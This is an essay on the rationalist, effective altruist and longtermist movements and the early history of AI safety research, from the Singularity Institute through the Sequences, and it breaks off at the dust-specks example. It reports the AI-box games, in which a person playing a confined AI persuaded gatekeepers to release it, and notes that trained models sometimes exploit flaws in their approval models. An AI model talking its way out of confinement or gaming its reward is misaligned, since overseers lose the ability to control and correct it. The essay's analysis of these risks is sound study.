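# The rationalist movement, longtermist ethics and the origins of AI safety research

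## Who the rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are

The rationalist movement grew up in the 2000s around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose writers wanted to reason better and make better decisions. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then act on their conclusions. Longtermism is the ethical view that making the far future go better is a key moral priority today. The three share many adherents, who tend to put numbers on uncertain questions. All three have close ties to the early history of AI safety research, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

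Members of the rationalist community use "rationality" for two skills, forming true beliefs and acting so as to achieve one's goals. They study probability theory and the psychology of systematic error to improve at both. Their name has no connection with the philosophy of Descartes. Their central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, whose long series of posts known as the Sequences gave the community much of its vocabulary. The community also gathered at Slate Star Codex, a blog that Scott Alexander began in 2013 and later continued as Astral Codex Ten.

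MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, gives its most careful definition in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). He describes an intellectual project, working out how to do the most good with given resources, and a practical project, using the findings to try to improve the world. He takes "the good" to mean well-being, at least as a working assumption, and counts everyone's well-being equally. Formally, two worlds containing the same finite set of people are equally good if the people of one can be paired off with those of the other so that both members of each pair are equally well off. The definition contains no claim about how much anyone must sacrifice, so someone who gives away 2% of her income and takes great care over where it goes is practising effective altruism in MacAskill's sense.

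*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) contrasts familiar calls for long-term thinking, which cover decades or perhaps a century, with longtermism, which considers how present choices will affect the world thousands or even millions of years from now. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* lists its premises: future people matter morally, there could be a very large number of them, and some actions open to us now affect how good or bad their world will be. Strong longtermism is the bolder claim that influencing the long-term future is *the* key priority, not just *a* key priority. MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017 for the bolder claim, but later used it without a modifier for the milder one because he thought far more people would accept that claim. He still wanted the term to exclude economists' practice of giving future well-being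 less weight merely because it comes later. At a typical discount rate of 1.5% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one three-millionth of a life today.

### Overlaps and boundaries

Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily in membership and ideas, and both believe that preventing human extinction should be a top priority, according to an AFP report that The Standard carried in October 2026. That fairly describes the people who matter most to the history of AI safety, but it fits effective altruism as a whole less well. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, works only on poverty. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 effective altruists, 41% named extreme poverty as a top cause, against 16% for AI and 10% for other existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. (Some respondents evidently named several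 causes, since the shares total more than 100%.) Spending followed a similar pattern. That year Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement that was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, spent $118 million on global health and development and $43 million on potential risks from advanced AI.

A donor can buy malaria nets without having an opinion about superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability in nearly every field. A rationalist need not be an altruist, since better judgement helps with selfish goals as well as generous ones, and some rationalists do not consider themselves effective altruists. Longtermism has defenders and critics among academic philosophers, economists and lawyers who may belong to neither movement.

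Counting members is harder still, because neither movement keeps a membership list. The closest substitute is the charity Giving What We Can's pledge to give at least 10% of one's income. It has 11,083 signatories, but signing it shows little about a person's beliefs. MacAskill calls the 2017 survey figures only suggestive, because anyone could choose to answer. Self-description is also unreliable, because people at the edges call themselves "post-rationalist" or "EA-adjacent" and the EA label has become a liability in Washington. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of EA, yet GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky was once his roommate and is now married to his sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic with him. Whether Amodei counts as a member depends on whether the test is allegiance or personal ties. Grants, job histories and signed texts are better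 evidence of influence than any count of members.

### A short chronology

Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* supplies the rationalist dates below and The Standard those of the two early charities.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence incorporates; since 2013 its name has been the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
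| November 2006 | The economist Robin Hanson starts Overcoming Bias, with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the early contributors |
| 2007 | Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld leave jobs in finance to launch GiveWell |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong, using his Overcoming Bias posts as its first material |
| 2009 | The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launch Giving What We Can |
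| December 2011 | A vote settles the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" |
| 2012 | The term "effective altruism" comes into public use |
| October 2017 | MacAskill proposes the term "longtermism" |

The name "effective altruism" came from a vote among seventeen people in December 2011. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a new project offering career advice, wanted a joint legal body so that they could pay staff, and the people involved also wanted a better word for themselves than "do-gooder". MacAskill dates the decision to 3 December, while the *Timeline of effective altruism* puts the vote on 5 December. "Rational altruism" and "strategic altruism" also had supporters, and nobody planned for the winning name to reach the public.

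The phrase was older, and its earlier uses come from the rationalist side. Jeff Kaufman, in *A Name for a Movement?*, found "effective altruist" in a post that Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias in 2007. In January 2003, a contributor to the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and related subjects, had written an entry headed "EffectiveAltruism". The contributor argued that $1,000 given to an AIDS foundation does good, but does more if it goes towards bringing about the singularity, the list's term for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. People concerned with AI were comparing causes in this way years before the charities existed, whether or not anyone in Oxford remembered the phrase.

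### The drowning child

The moral argument behind the Oxford side of the movement is much older than either blog. In November 1971, with millions of refugees from East Bengal short of food and shelter, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, which Giving What We Can has reproduced. He imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He plainly ought to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. His principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to. His argument needs only a weaker version, that we ought to prevent something *very* bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

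In both versions, distance makes no moral difference, so a stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. The number of other people who could help makes no difference either. Singer considers someone who thinks he owes only £5 because £5 from everybody would be enough. That would be right if everybody did give £5, but they do not, so a larger gift prevents more suffering. Singer concludes that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that spending the money on new clothes one does not need is wrong.

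Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can under the influence of this essay, but they softened it. Its organisers tried presenting the pledge as an obligation and as an opportunity, and MacAskill reports that "opportunity" won over far more people. They also asked which of many possible rescues does the most good, a question Singer's example leaves aside. Singer's principle gets its force from the one child in front of us, but someone who strictly maximises the good may have to leave her to save more people elsewhere. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah asked in 2006 whether a man in an expensive suit should let the child drown, sell the suit and use the money to save several children elsewhere. Appiah thought he should save the drowning child. In a 2015 debate, MacAskill was asked to choose between saving a child from a burning building and saving a Picasso that could be sold for charity.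 He chose the Picasso, though he later accepted that an effective altruist might do the most good only within limits, such as special obligations to people nearby.

Singer's refugees were also alive and in known need. Extending his reasoning from distant people to future people requires acting on guesses about what will happen and deciding how to weigh outcomes that may never occur. Longtermists rely mainly on two tools from probability theory to do this.

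### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising the probability of a claim when evidence arrives. Yudkowsky taught it with a medical test in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, which the website Read the Sequences carries in abridged form. In his example, 1% of forty-year-old women who go for routine screening have breast cancer. Mammography gives a positive result for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. The reader has to work out how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

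Take 10,000 women. A hundred have cancer, and 80 of these test positive. Of the other 9,900, about 950 test positive as well. That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80 are real, and 80 divided by 1,030 is 7.8%. As a formula:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

The bar means "given". The starting figure of 1% is the *prior* probability and the resulting 7.8% is the *posterior*. In the studies that Yudkowsky cites, only about 15% of doctors got this right. Most answered between 70% and 80%, in effect ignoring the prior and relying on the test's detection rate. When researchers stated the problem in counts of women instead of percentages, 46% of doctors answered correctly.

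A positive result is 80/9.6, or about 8.3, times as likely in a woman with cancer as in one without it, so it multiplies the odds of cancer by 8.3, from 1:99 to roughly 1:12. Similar evidence would still leave a much rarer disease unlikely. If one woman in a million had cancer, and the test caught 80% of cases with 10% false positives, a positive result would raise a woman's chance of having it only to about one in 125,000.

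So the prior matters a great deal. In the medical example, epidemiologists can measure how common breast cancer is, but rationalists went on to apply the rule to questions such as superintelligence, where there are no past cases to count. Two people can apply the rule correctly to such a question and still reach very different conclusions because they started with very different priors.

### Expected value

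Rationalists and effective altruists commonly use expected value to decide what to do. They multiply the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability and add up the results. In *Feeling Moral*, on the same website, Yudkowsky offers a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. He would take the gamble because its expected value is 0.9 × 500 = 450 lives, though most people prefer the certainty.

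Yudkowsky then describes the same choice in terms of deaths. Either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 do. Most people now take the gamble. The options haven't changed, so at least one of the two answers must come from the wording. He advises people to set aside the feeling and "shut up and multiply".

The reversal is good evidence that people's intuitions about such choices are unreliable, but weaker evidence that they should rely on expected value instead. Someone who chose the certain 400 under both descriptions would be consistent, only more cautious than Yudkowsky. His case against such caution also depends on the premise that the five-hundredth life saved is worth as much as the first, and even a person who agrees with that may dislike a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone. The disagreement matters more as the numbers grow.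 A one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people has an expected value of 1,000 lives, more than either option in the example, although it will almost certainly save no one. Much of the argument over longtermism concerns whether to rely on expected value when the probabilities are so small and the stakes so large.

### Utilitarianism and the total view

Expected-value reasoning requires an account of what is valuable, such as utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counted impartially. A utilitarian then has to decide whether people who might never exist count. On the *total view* they do, and adding a happy life makes the world better, much as improving an existing life does. Others hold that morality is about making people happy, and that creating happy people is not good in itself. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether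 "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*, shows how much the answer matters. Preventing human extinction might be like saving the 8 billion people now alive, or like saving 625 quadrillion, one estimate of how many could ever be born. The larger figure is about 78 million times the smaller. Bostrom based an early and influential argument for reducing existential risk on numbers of this kind.

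Longtermism is a claim about priorities, not a branch of utilitarianism, which is a complete theory of right and wrong. A person can hold either view without the other. A utilitarian who doubts that anyone can predict the effects of an action a thousand years out may put all her money into malaria nets. Someone who rejects utilitarianism may still be a longtermist because she believes that each generation owes its successors a liveable world.

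Effective altruism also differs from utilitarianism. According to MacAskill, it does not require people to sacrifice their own interests whenever others would gain more, it does not permit every means to a good end, and it allows for goods other than total well-being. Critics who treat the two as the same have some reason to, since 52.8% of respondents to the 2017 survey said they leaned towards utilitarianism.

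Concern about extinction does not require longtermism either. Cutting the risk of extinction this century by one in ten thousand would save 800,000 of today's 8 billion people in expectation. A person who gives no weight to future generations could think that well worth funding if she believed the risk was real and the work would reduce it.

### How a movement can shape a research field

A movement can affect a field of research by supplying ideas, people, money and places to publish. Researchers may take up its concepts and arguments, with or without credit. Some people first learn of a problem through the movement and then make a career of working on it. Money pays for salaries, institutes and conferences, and places to publish carry work that journals would not yet accept. Overcoming Bias was one such place, where Hanson and Bostrom, both academics, wrote alongside Yudkowsky.

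The four channels can operate separately. A foundation can pay a computer scientist who has never read LessWrong, and someone who dislikes the bloggers can still accept an argument from their blog. MacAskill credits the EA community with "significant impetus and support" in making technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research. He is judging a movement he helped found, and testing his claim requires asking which of the four channels was responsible and whether the field would have developed anyway.

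## The Singularity Institute, 2000–2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two fellow transhumanists founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 to bring about superintelligence. By 2008 Yudkowsky thought that anyone who built a superintelligence without first solving the problem of its goals would probably destroy humanity. At the time, very few academics noticed his reasons for changing his mind, but AI safety researchers later adopted them.

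### The Extropians and SL4

Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of the human brain. In the 1990s many of them talked on the mailing list of the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation with a strong faith in technological progress. In September 1998 subscribers to the list, called Extropians, spent two weeks debating the singularity with Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the term. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) includes messages from Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and the programmer Hal Finney, who asked whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

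Some subscribers already compared causes by lives saved per dollar. One estimated that if the Extropy Institute's existence brought the singularity four days closer, it would save about six lives for every ten dollars, and doubted that the Red Cross could match that. This assumed that the singularity would save people, and another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, replied that it was not at all clear that it would help billions of people rather than destroy them.

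Yudkowsky wanted action more than debate. In March 1999 he launched a restricted mailing list, announced in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), for people who hoped to reach the singularity "as fast as possible". Speculation about the future was off topic. SL4, a more open list, followed in February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for ranking ideas about the future by how much they would alarm people.

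### The founding

In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky, then twenty, outlined a complete route to superintelligence and said he intended to spend his life making it real. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who soon became Sabine Atkins. In *Introducing another Atkins*, she told the Extropians that she had met her husband on their mailing list. The couple provided the institute's first funding.

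The institute's tax return gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". American charities file that form after the year has ended, so the wording is weak evidence that safety was part of the founders' plan in July 2000. It does match what the institute was saying publicly by the following April, when it gained tax-exempt status. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky announced that the institute was studying "goal architectures for benevolence" and had begun to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects.

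### Why Yudkowsky first expected a superintelligence to be good

In September 2008, Yudkowsky described his earlier beliefs in a series of blog posts, which he wrote from memory because he could not bear to reread his old work. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admits that he is unsure of the order of events and even the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. But he had already acknowledged his main error in a 2004 message to SL4, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that he had once been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

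Yudkowsky grew up distrusting caution. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalls reading the science writer Jerry Pournelle at the age of nine and learning to see history as a contest between engineers and the people who had opposed vaccines and steam engines. He still cited an estimate that slow approval of medicines in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000. One reader objected that the estimate omits the quack remedies that nobody tries to sell because regulators would reject them. More fundamentally, the historical record is a limited guide to superintelligence because it covers only technologies whose failures left survivors to learn from them.

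In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructs the argument he held in 1997. Either some outcomes are really better than others or nothing matters, in which case every outcome has a value of zero. Let *p* be the probability that something matters. Let *B* be the value of building a superintelligence if so, and *N* the value of not building one. The expected gain from building is then:

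p × (B − N) + (1 − p) × (0 − 0) = p × (B − N)

Yudkowsky argued that the possibility that nothing matters gives us no reason to choose one action over another, so we should act as if life has meaning, even without knowing what it is. Philosophers had failed to find out in 2,500 years, but he thought a superintelligence could, and he assumed that it would then do what was right. By this reasoning, if it wiped out humanity, either that was the right thing to do or nothing was right or wrong. He also thought delay was dangerous, because someone might develop nanotechnology weapons first.

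The algebra is correct, but the argument omits the possibility that some things do matter and the superintelligence doesn't care about them. *B* could then be catastrophically low. Yudkowsky explains in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he overlooked this because he had equated what is right with an argument that would compel any mind.

### The independence of intelligence and goals

Yudkowsky gave up the view slowly. He recalls in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that until 2000 he wanted any superintelligence, built by any method that might work. He then began to study how to give an AI a morality, but only as a fallback in case life turned out to be meaningless. In 2001 he still planned for the institute to start writing code as soon as it had enough money.

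The general idea of an optimisation process, a system that steers events towards whatever ranks highly by some standard, finally changed his mind around 2002. Natural selection is an optimisation process whose standard is reproduction, regardless of kindness, so it has produced eyes and wings but also wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. A superintelligence would be a far more powerful optimisation process, but that power would not make its standard a good one.

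A LessWrong reader, answering a question from another called Tiiba, illustrated the point with two programs. The first is a superintelligence that tries to maximise value. The second is identical except that a gnome sits at the start of its decision procedure and changes "maximise" to "minimise". The second program understands morality exactly as well as the first and uses that understanding to do the opposite. (The same reader thought that Yudkowsky coined "Friendly AI" on realising this, but he was already using the term in 2001.)

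In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky argues that if the second program's code contains no preference for good outcomes, learning which outcomes are good will not give it a reason to change. Anyone who expects the program to notice its mistake and correct it, he says, is imagining a reasonable ghost inside the machine that reads the code and decides whether to obey, when the code is the AI itself.

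Nick Bostrom later gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to this claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Some philosophers reject it because they think nobody can fully understand a moral truth without feeling some pull to act on it. Others point out that education often seems to make people morally better. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because knowledge can guide the sympathy people already have for one another, and an AI might have none. The thesis concerns only which minds are possible, so Yudkowsky needed a further argument, about how hard it is to specify good goals, to show that a dangerous mind is likely.

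### Creating Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky set out to describe the design of a benevolent AI. He warned against assuming that it would think like a person. He argued that humans resent their masters and seek power because evolution gave them those tendencies, and that an AI would not acquire them merely by becoming intelligent. Its behaviour would depend on how its goals were designed.

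Yudkowsky's main proposal was that an AI should treat its goals as uncertain. If programmers simply write down a goal, an AI that pursues it has no reason to let them change it later, even if they made a mistake. He wanted the AI to treat what the programmers told it as evidence about what Friendliness is. It would then expect its current goals to contain errors and would have a reason of its own to accept corrections.

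He soon disowned the details. On his homepage, he later advised readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Researchers still want an AI that accepts correction, but they have not adopted his design.

Yudkowsky tested whether confining an AI would work, since it looks simpler than designing the AI's goals. He played a captive AI and tried to persuade a human "gatekeeper" to release him, using only typed conversation. Timelines Wiki lists three such games between March 2002 and August 2005, and he persuaded the gatekeeper in all three. He did not publish the conversations, and his opponents were people from his own circle, so the results show only that some interested people gave in. They are still a reason not to be completely confident in confinement, because a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than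 Yudkowsky.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky had turned to what a Friendly AI should aim at. Telling it "Do what I want" is risky even if it understands the words. In a later post, *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he points out that an AI could satisfy the instruction by altering the person until he wanted something easy to supply. People also want things because they are misinformed. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, an AI that follows his request won't get him the diamond.

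Yudkowsky's answer was *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a May 2004 paper. "Volition" means what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. "Extrapolated" means that the AI has to predict this, since nobody can find out by asking. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only where humanity's predicted wishes agree and it is confident in its prediction.

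He had political as well as philosophical reasons for the proposal. If programmers wrote their own moral views into a superintelligence, they would fix those views permanently, including any mistakes their descendants might have come to regret. Other groups would also have reason to fight over who did the programming. Basing the AI on everyone's volition reduces that incentive, because no one gains a larger share by building it first.

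Philosophers had long discussed similar accounts of value, which hold that what is good for a person is what she would want if fully informed. In 2008 Toby Ord, who launched Giving What We Can the following year, asked Yudkowsky whether his view of morality amounted to one of these accounts. Yudkowsky took the question as a sign that he had explained himself badly.

The proposal has serious gaps. Yudkowsky offered no procedure for computing anyone's extrapolated volition, let alone humanity's. Better-informed people might disagree more than they do now, leaving the AI with little to act on. Animals count only if humans would, on reflection, want them to. The paper is better read as a statement of the problem, because "do what people want" is not a specification until someone decides which people, which wants and under what conditions.

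### The chapter in Global Catastrophic Risks

Yudkowsky wrote "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in about 2005 for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, co-edited the book. The institute's most prominent academic publication of these years thus came about through a connection within the transhumanist movement.

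Two arguments in the chapter have lasted. One concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses the better design to improve itself again. The British statistician I. J. Good had described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each fission causes more than one other on average. In the first reactor, in 1942, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 others, a rate at which the reaction doubles about every 1,155 generations. At 0.9994, it would have died out. Likewise, an AI might improve slowly for years and then accelerate sharply once each improvement led to slightly more than one other.

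The comparison shows that such a jump is possible, but Yudkowsky had no figure for AI equivalent to *k*, which physicists could measure. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, the process may slow to a stop or continue at a steady pace.

The other argument is that benevolent AI is hard to build because human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds, and most of the others would not share our values. An AI could kill us without hating us, simply because it had another use for our atoms. Counting possible minds proves little, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Yudkowsky's example of how engineers might fail is more persuasive. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that superintelligent machines should learn to recognise human happiness from signs such as smiles and voices, and then try to produce it. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine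 might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces, which could fit what it had learned better than real people do.

Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had drawn his analogy from simple image classifiers and that it did not apply to reinforcement learning in general. He had also revised his scheme in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's model of happiness. Companies now train language models in a broadly similar way, using human judgements to build a model of what people approve of. Those systems sometimes learn to exploit errors in the approval model, which supports Yudkowsky's concern but not his prediction of how severe the consequences would be.

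### Money, staff and academic neglect

For most of this period the institute had only a handful of people. In July 2001 it began work on Flare, a programming language for building AI, and dropped it in 2003. In April of that year Yudkowsky was still asking on SL4 for programmers and an executive director. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute appointed its first director, Tyler Emerson, in March 2004 and moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Yudkowsky had meanwhile grown frustrated with how people on SL4 reasoned. According to LessWrong's own history, he later turned to teaching rationality because of the need for capable researchers.

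The move brought the institute closer to wealthy donors. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, led a challenge that matched other people's gifts up to $100,000 between December 2005 and February 2006. He also helped pay for the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began in 2006 and later played a part in the founding of DeepMind. The institute took in $631,794 in 2009. Early in 2011 its staff told Karnofsky, who became its best-known critic, that it spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. They said $250,000 of this came from Thiel, which was between a third and a half of the total.

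Academic AI researchers mostly ignored the institute. Apart from a presentation at Stanford in 2005, its staff spoke mainly to transhumanists and life-extension enthusiasts. In the same interview, Karnofsky told the staff that the well-known people best placed to judge their arguments did not seem to engage with them. The institute had given specialists few papers or working programs to examine, and their silence does not show that the arguments were wrong.

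### Studying safety before the systems existed

Many people doubted that anyone could usefully study the safety of a machine that nobody knew how to build. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, made this case in the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for a general AI would probably miss important things, and would take longer than it took to build the first powerful AI. He thought a small group working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods was unlikely to finish first, and so unlikely to affect the future.

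Yudkowsky answered that "do the right thing" describes the whole AI, so Friendliness can't be added to a finished machine as a module. In his view, research on Friendliness is research on general AI that rules out unstable designs. He said he had already worked out a handful of basic problems, which looked fatal to him, and that other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there was no point in arriving sooner with a plan that led to disaster.

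Legg was right about the details. Engineers now train large neural networks on data instead of writing the systems' goals in code, so the architecture in *Creating Friendly AI* mostly does not apply. But people could see without a working system that a capable machine might pursue the wrong goal, or that its makers might find it hard to specify the right one.

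## LessWrong and the teaching of rationality

When Yudkowsky began blogging in 2006, he had spent years explaining his ideas about AI to people who did nothing with them. He had believed the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that anyone who truly grasps a piece of physics can make it clear to a grandmother. In *Double Illusion of Transparency* he describes his shock at finding this untrue. He decided that his listeners lacked foundations, and that he would have to start with what he had worked out about human reasoning before he thought about AI.

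According to LessWrong's own history, he had also tried to teach people Bayes' theorem and failed. He returned to teaching only after making less progress than he wanted in his AI safety research. In both accounts he assumed that people who reasoned better would agree with him about AI. His readers' agreement could not confirm this, because they learned his methods and his conclusions from the same posts.

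### Overcoming Bias and the Sequences

Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main writers on Overcoming Bias, but an early version of the site listed 21 contributors, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. They included the economist Justin Wolfers, the philosopher Michael Huemer and Hal Finney from the Extropians' list. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog how suddenly an AI might improve itself, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book.

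The Sequences consist mostly of Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, according to Miller's *Review of RATIONALITY*. MIRI published them in 2015 as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. Yudkowsky later thought he had spent too long on beliefs and not enough on practical decisions, especially everyday ones, according to a summary of his introduction in *Rationality Reading Group*. He did not invent most of the philosophy. Zack M. Davis, who defended the Sequences in a letter to the journalist Cade Metz in August 2025, credited them with popularising their underlying insights.

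LessWrong opened to posts from other members on 5 March 2009. Readers could vote posts and comments up or down, as on Reddit. The site at first banned discussion of the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI, so early members came more for its lessons on reasoning than for its founder's views on AI.

Discussion of AI soon resumed on LessWrong. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might torture simulations of people who had heard of it and failed to help build it. Yudkowsky removed the post, partly because he feared it would distress readers. He also banned the subject for five years, which made the idea famous.

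### Beliefs as probabilities

Yudkowsky taught his readers to hold a belief with some probability and to revise it by Bayes' rule, whereas people usually talk as if they either believe a claim or don't. Someone who does this well is right about 70% of the time when she is 70% sure. Giving numbers lets others check her record, which they could not do if she only ever said "probably".

A further consequence is that nobody can expect, on average, to become more confident. In the mammogram example, a woman starts with a 1% chance of having cancer. About 10.3% of women get a positive result, which raises the chance to 7.8%, and the other 89.7% get a negative one, which lowers it to about 0.22%. Averaging the two results by how often they occur gives:

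0.103 × 7.8% + 0.897 × 0.22% ≈ 1%

This is exactly where she began. By the same reasoning, anyone who is sure that another month of reading will convince them that AI is dangerous should already be convinced.

The habit of stating beliefs as probabilities changes how people treat unlikely disasters. "I don't think AI will kill everyone" could mean a probability of 40% or of one in a billion, and a person who has to choose a number can no longer treat the two alike. Stating a number makes disagreement easier to see, but it adds no evidence, so the number may still be little better than a guess.

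### Scope insensitivity

In May 2007 Yudkowsky turned to how people respond to the size of the stakes. *Scope Insensitivity* opens with a study in which researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save different numbers of migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The number of birds barely affected the sums.

| Birds saved | Average offer | Offer per bird |
|---|---|---|
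| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

People offered only 10% more money for a hundred times as many birds. One explanation is that they picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. Another is that they pay for the satisfaction of doing their duty, which costs the same however many birds there are.

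Yudkowsky also gave examples involving human lives. When researchers raised the stated risk of chlorinated drinking water from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, a roughly 600-fold increase, the amount people would pay to avoid it only quadrupled, from $3.78 to $15.23. People also gave far more support to a health programme that would save 4,500 refugees when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000.

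Readers commenting on *Scope Insensitivity* offered more innocent explanations. A donor's budget does not grow with the flock. He may also assume that a bigger rescue will have more donors, or that his own $80 will save the same few birds in any case. These are good reasons not to offer a hundred times as much, but they do less to explain the refugee result, where the number of people saved was the same and only the size of the camp differed. (Even there, one reader suggested, a programme that helps a larger share of a camp might seem more likely to work.)

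Exxon commissioned and paid for the bird study after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when it expected litigation over environmental damage. This weakens the study as evidence, because the company had an interest in showing that people's answers to such surveys were unreliable. Another reader pointed to a book by Kopp, Pommerehne and Schwarz that lists studies in which people did respond to scope. The evidence supports the claim that people often give numbers too little weight, but not that they always ignore them.

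### From multiplication to utilitarianism

Yudkowsky's remedy was to "shut up and multiply", a slogan he had applied to the choice between saving 400 lives for certain and gambling on saving 500. Paul Gowder, a fellow contributor to Overcoming Bias, objected that he was relying on utilitarian intuitions without arguing for them. Yudkowsky replied in January 2008 with *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*.

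He starts from the preference for saving more lives rather than fewer. Suppose a donor has $100 and can spend it all on one project that saves 50,000 people, or divide it among five that save 5,000 each. If saving 5,000 feels as good to her as saving 50,000, she may choose the five projects and save only half as many people. Anyone who wants to save as many people as possible has to add up the results of all their choices.

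He then claims that the value of saving a life does not depend on how many other people exist or how well they are doing. Otherwise, he asks, why would helping one sick child be worth less because billions of other children are alive? If saving one life is worth *v*, saving *n* lives is worth *n* × *v*. Weighting by probability gives the value of a chance *p* of saving them:

p × n × v

Yudkowsky also denies that any value has absolute priority over the rest. People who insist that no amount of money is worth a life will still drive an extra mile to save $10, despite the small added risk of death. If life always came first, tiny effects on the risk of death would settle every decision. He took the point from the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who had noticed that if Isaac Asimov's fictional robots gave strict priority to the law against letting humans come to harm, the other two laws would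 never show in their behaviour.

The formula has no term for who the people are, or where or when they live. A stranger therefore counts as much as a neighbour, as Singer also concluded, and the number of people affected largely determines the result. A project that is certain to save 1,000 people is worth 1,000*v*. One that lowers the chance of everyone's death by one in a million is worth 8,000*v* with 8 billion people alive, and far more if future people count. This reasoning can lead someone who started by correcting a bias about birds to work on preventing human extinction.

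Someone can accept these studies without concluding that value rises in strict proportion to numbers. The studies show only that people's feelings do not keep up with numbers. A parent may think that her own child's life should count for more in her decisions than a stranger's without making any error in arithmetic. One reader of the original example, a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500, objected to simply multiplying lives by probabilities because of the risk of extinction. He argued that if these were the last people on Earth, saving the 400 would be better, because the gamble carries a 10% chance of ending humanity.

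Others objected to the probability, since real decision-makers don't have a reliable figure like 90% to work with. Yudkowsky himself taught that people underestimate how hard their projects will be. Such an error matters little if the choice is between 400 lives and 450, but it matters a great deal if the case for a project depends on whether a probability is one in a million or one in a trillion.

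Yudkowsky's utilitarianism had limits, since he did not think happiness was the only good. He would rather people composed music than unconscious machines did, so that someone could have the joy of composing. He thought that judging the value of a single event could be complex, but that once its value was settled, one should simply multiply it by the quantities and probabilities involved.

### Torture and dust specks

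In October 2007 Yudkowsky had taken the same idea to an extreme. He asked readers whether they would prefer that one person be horribly tortured for fifty years or that 3^^^3 people each get a dust speck in the eye, a momentary irritation with no further effects.

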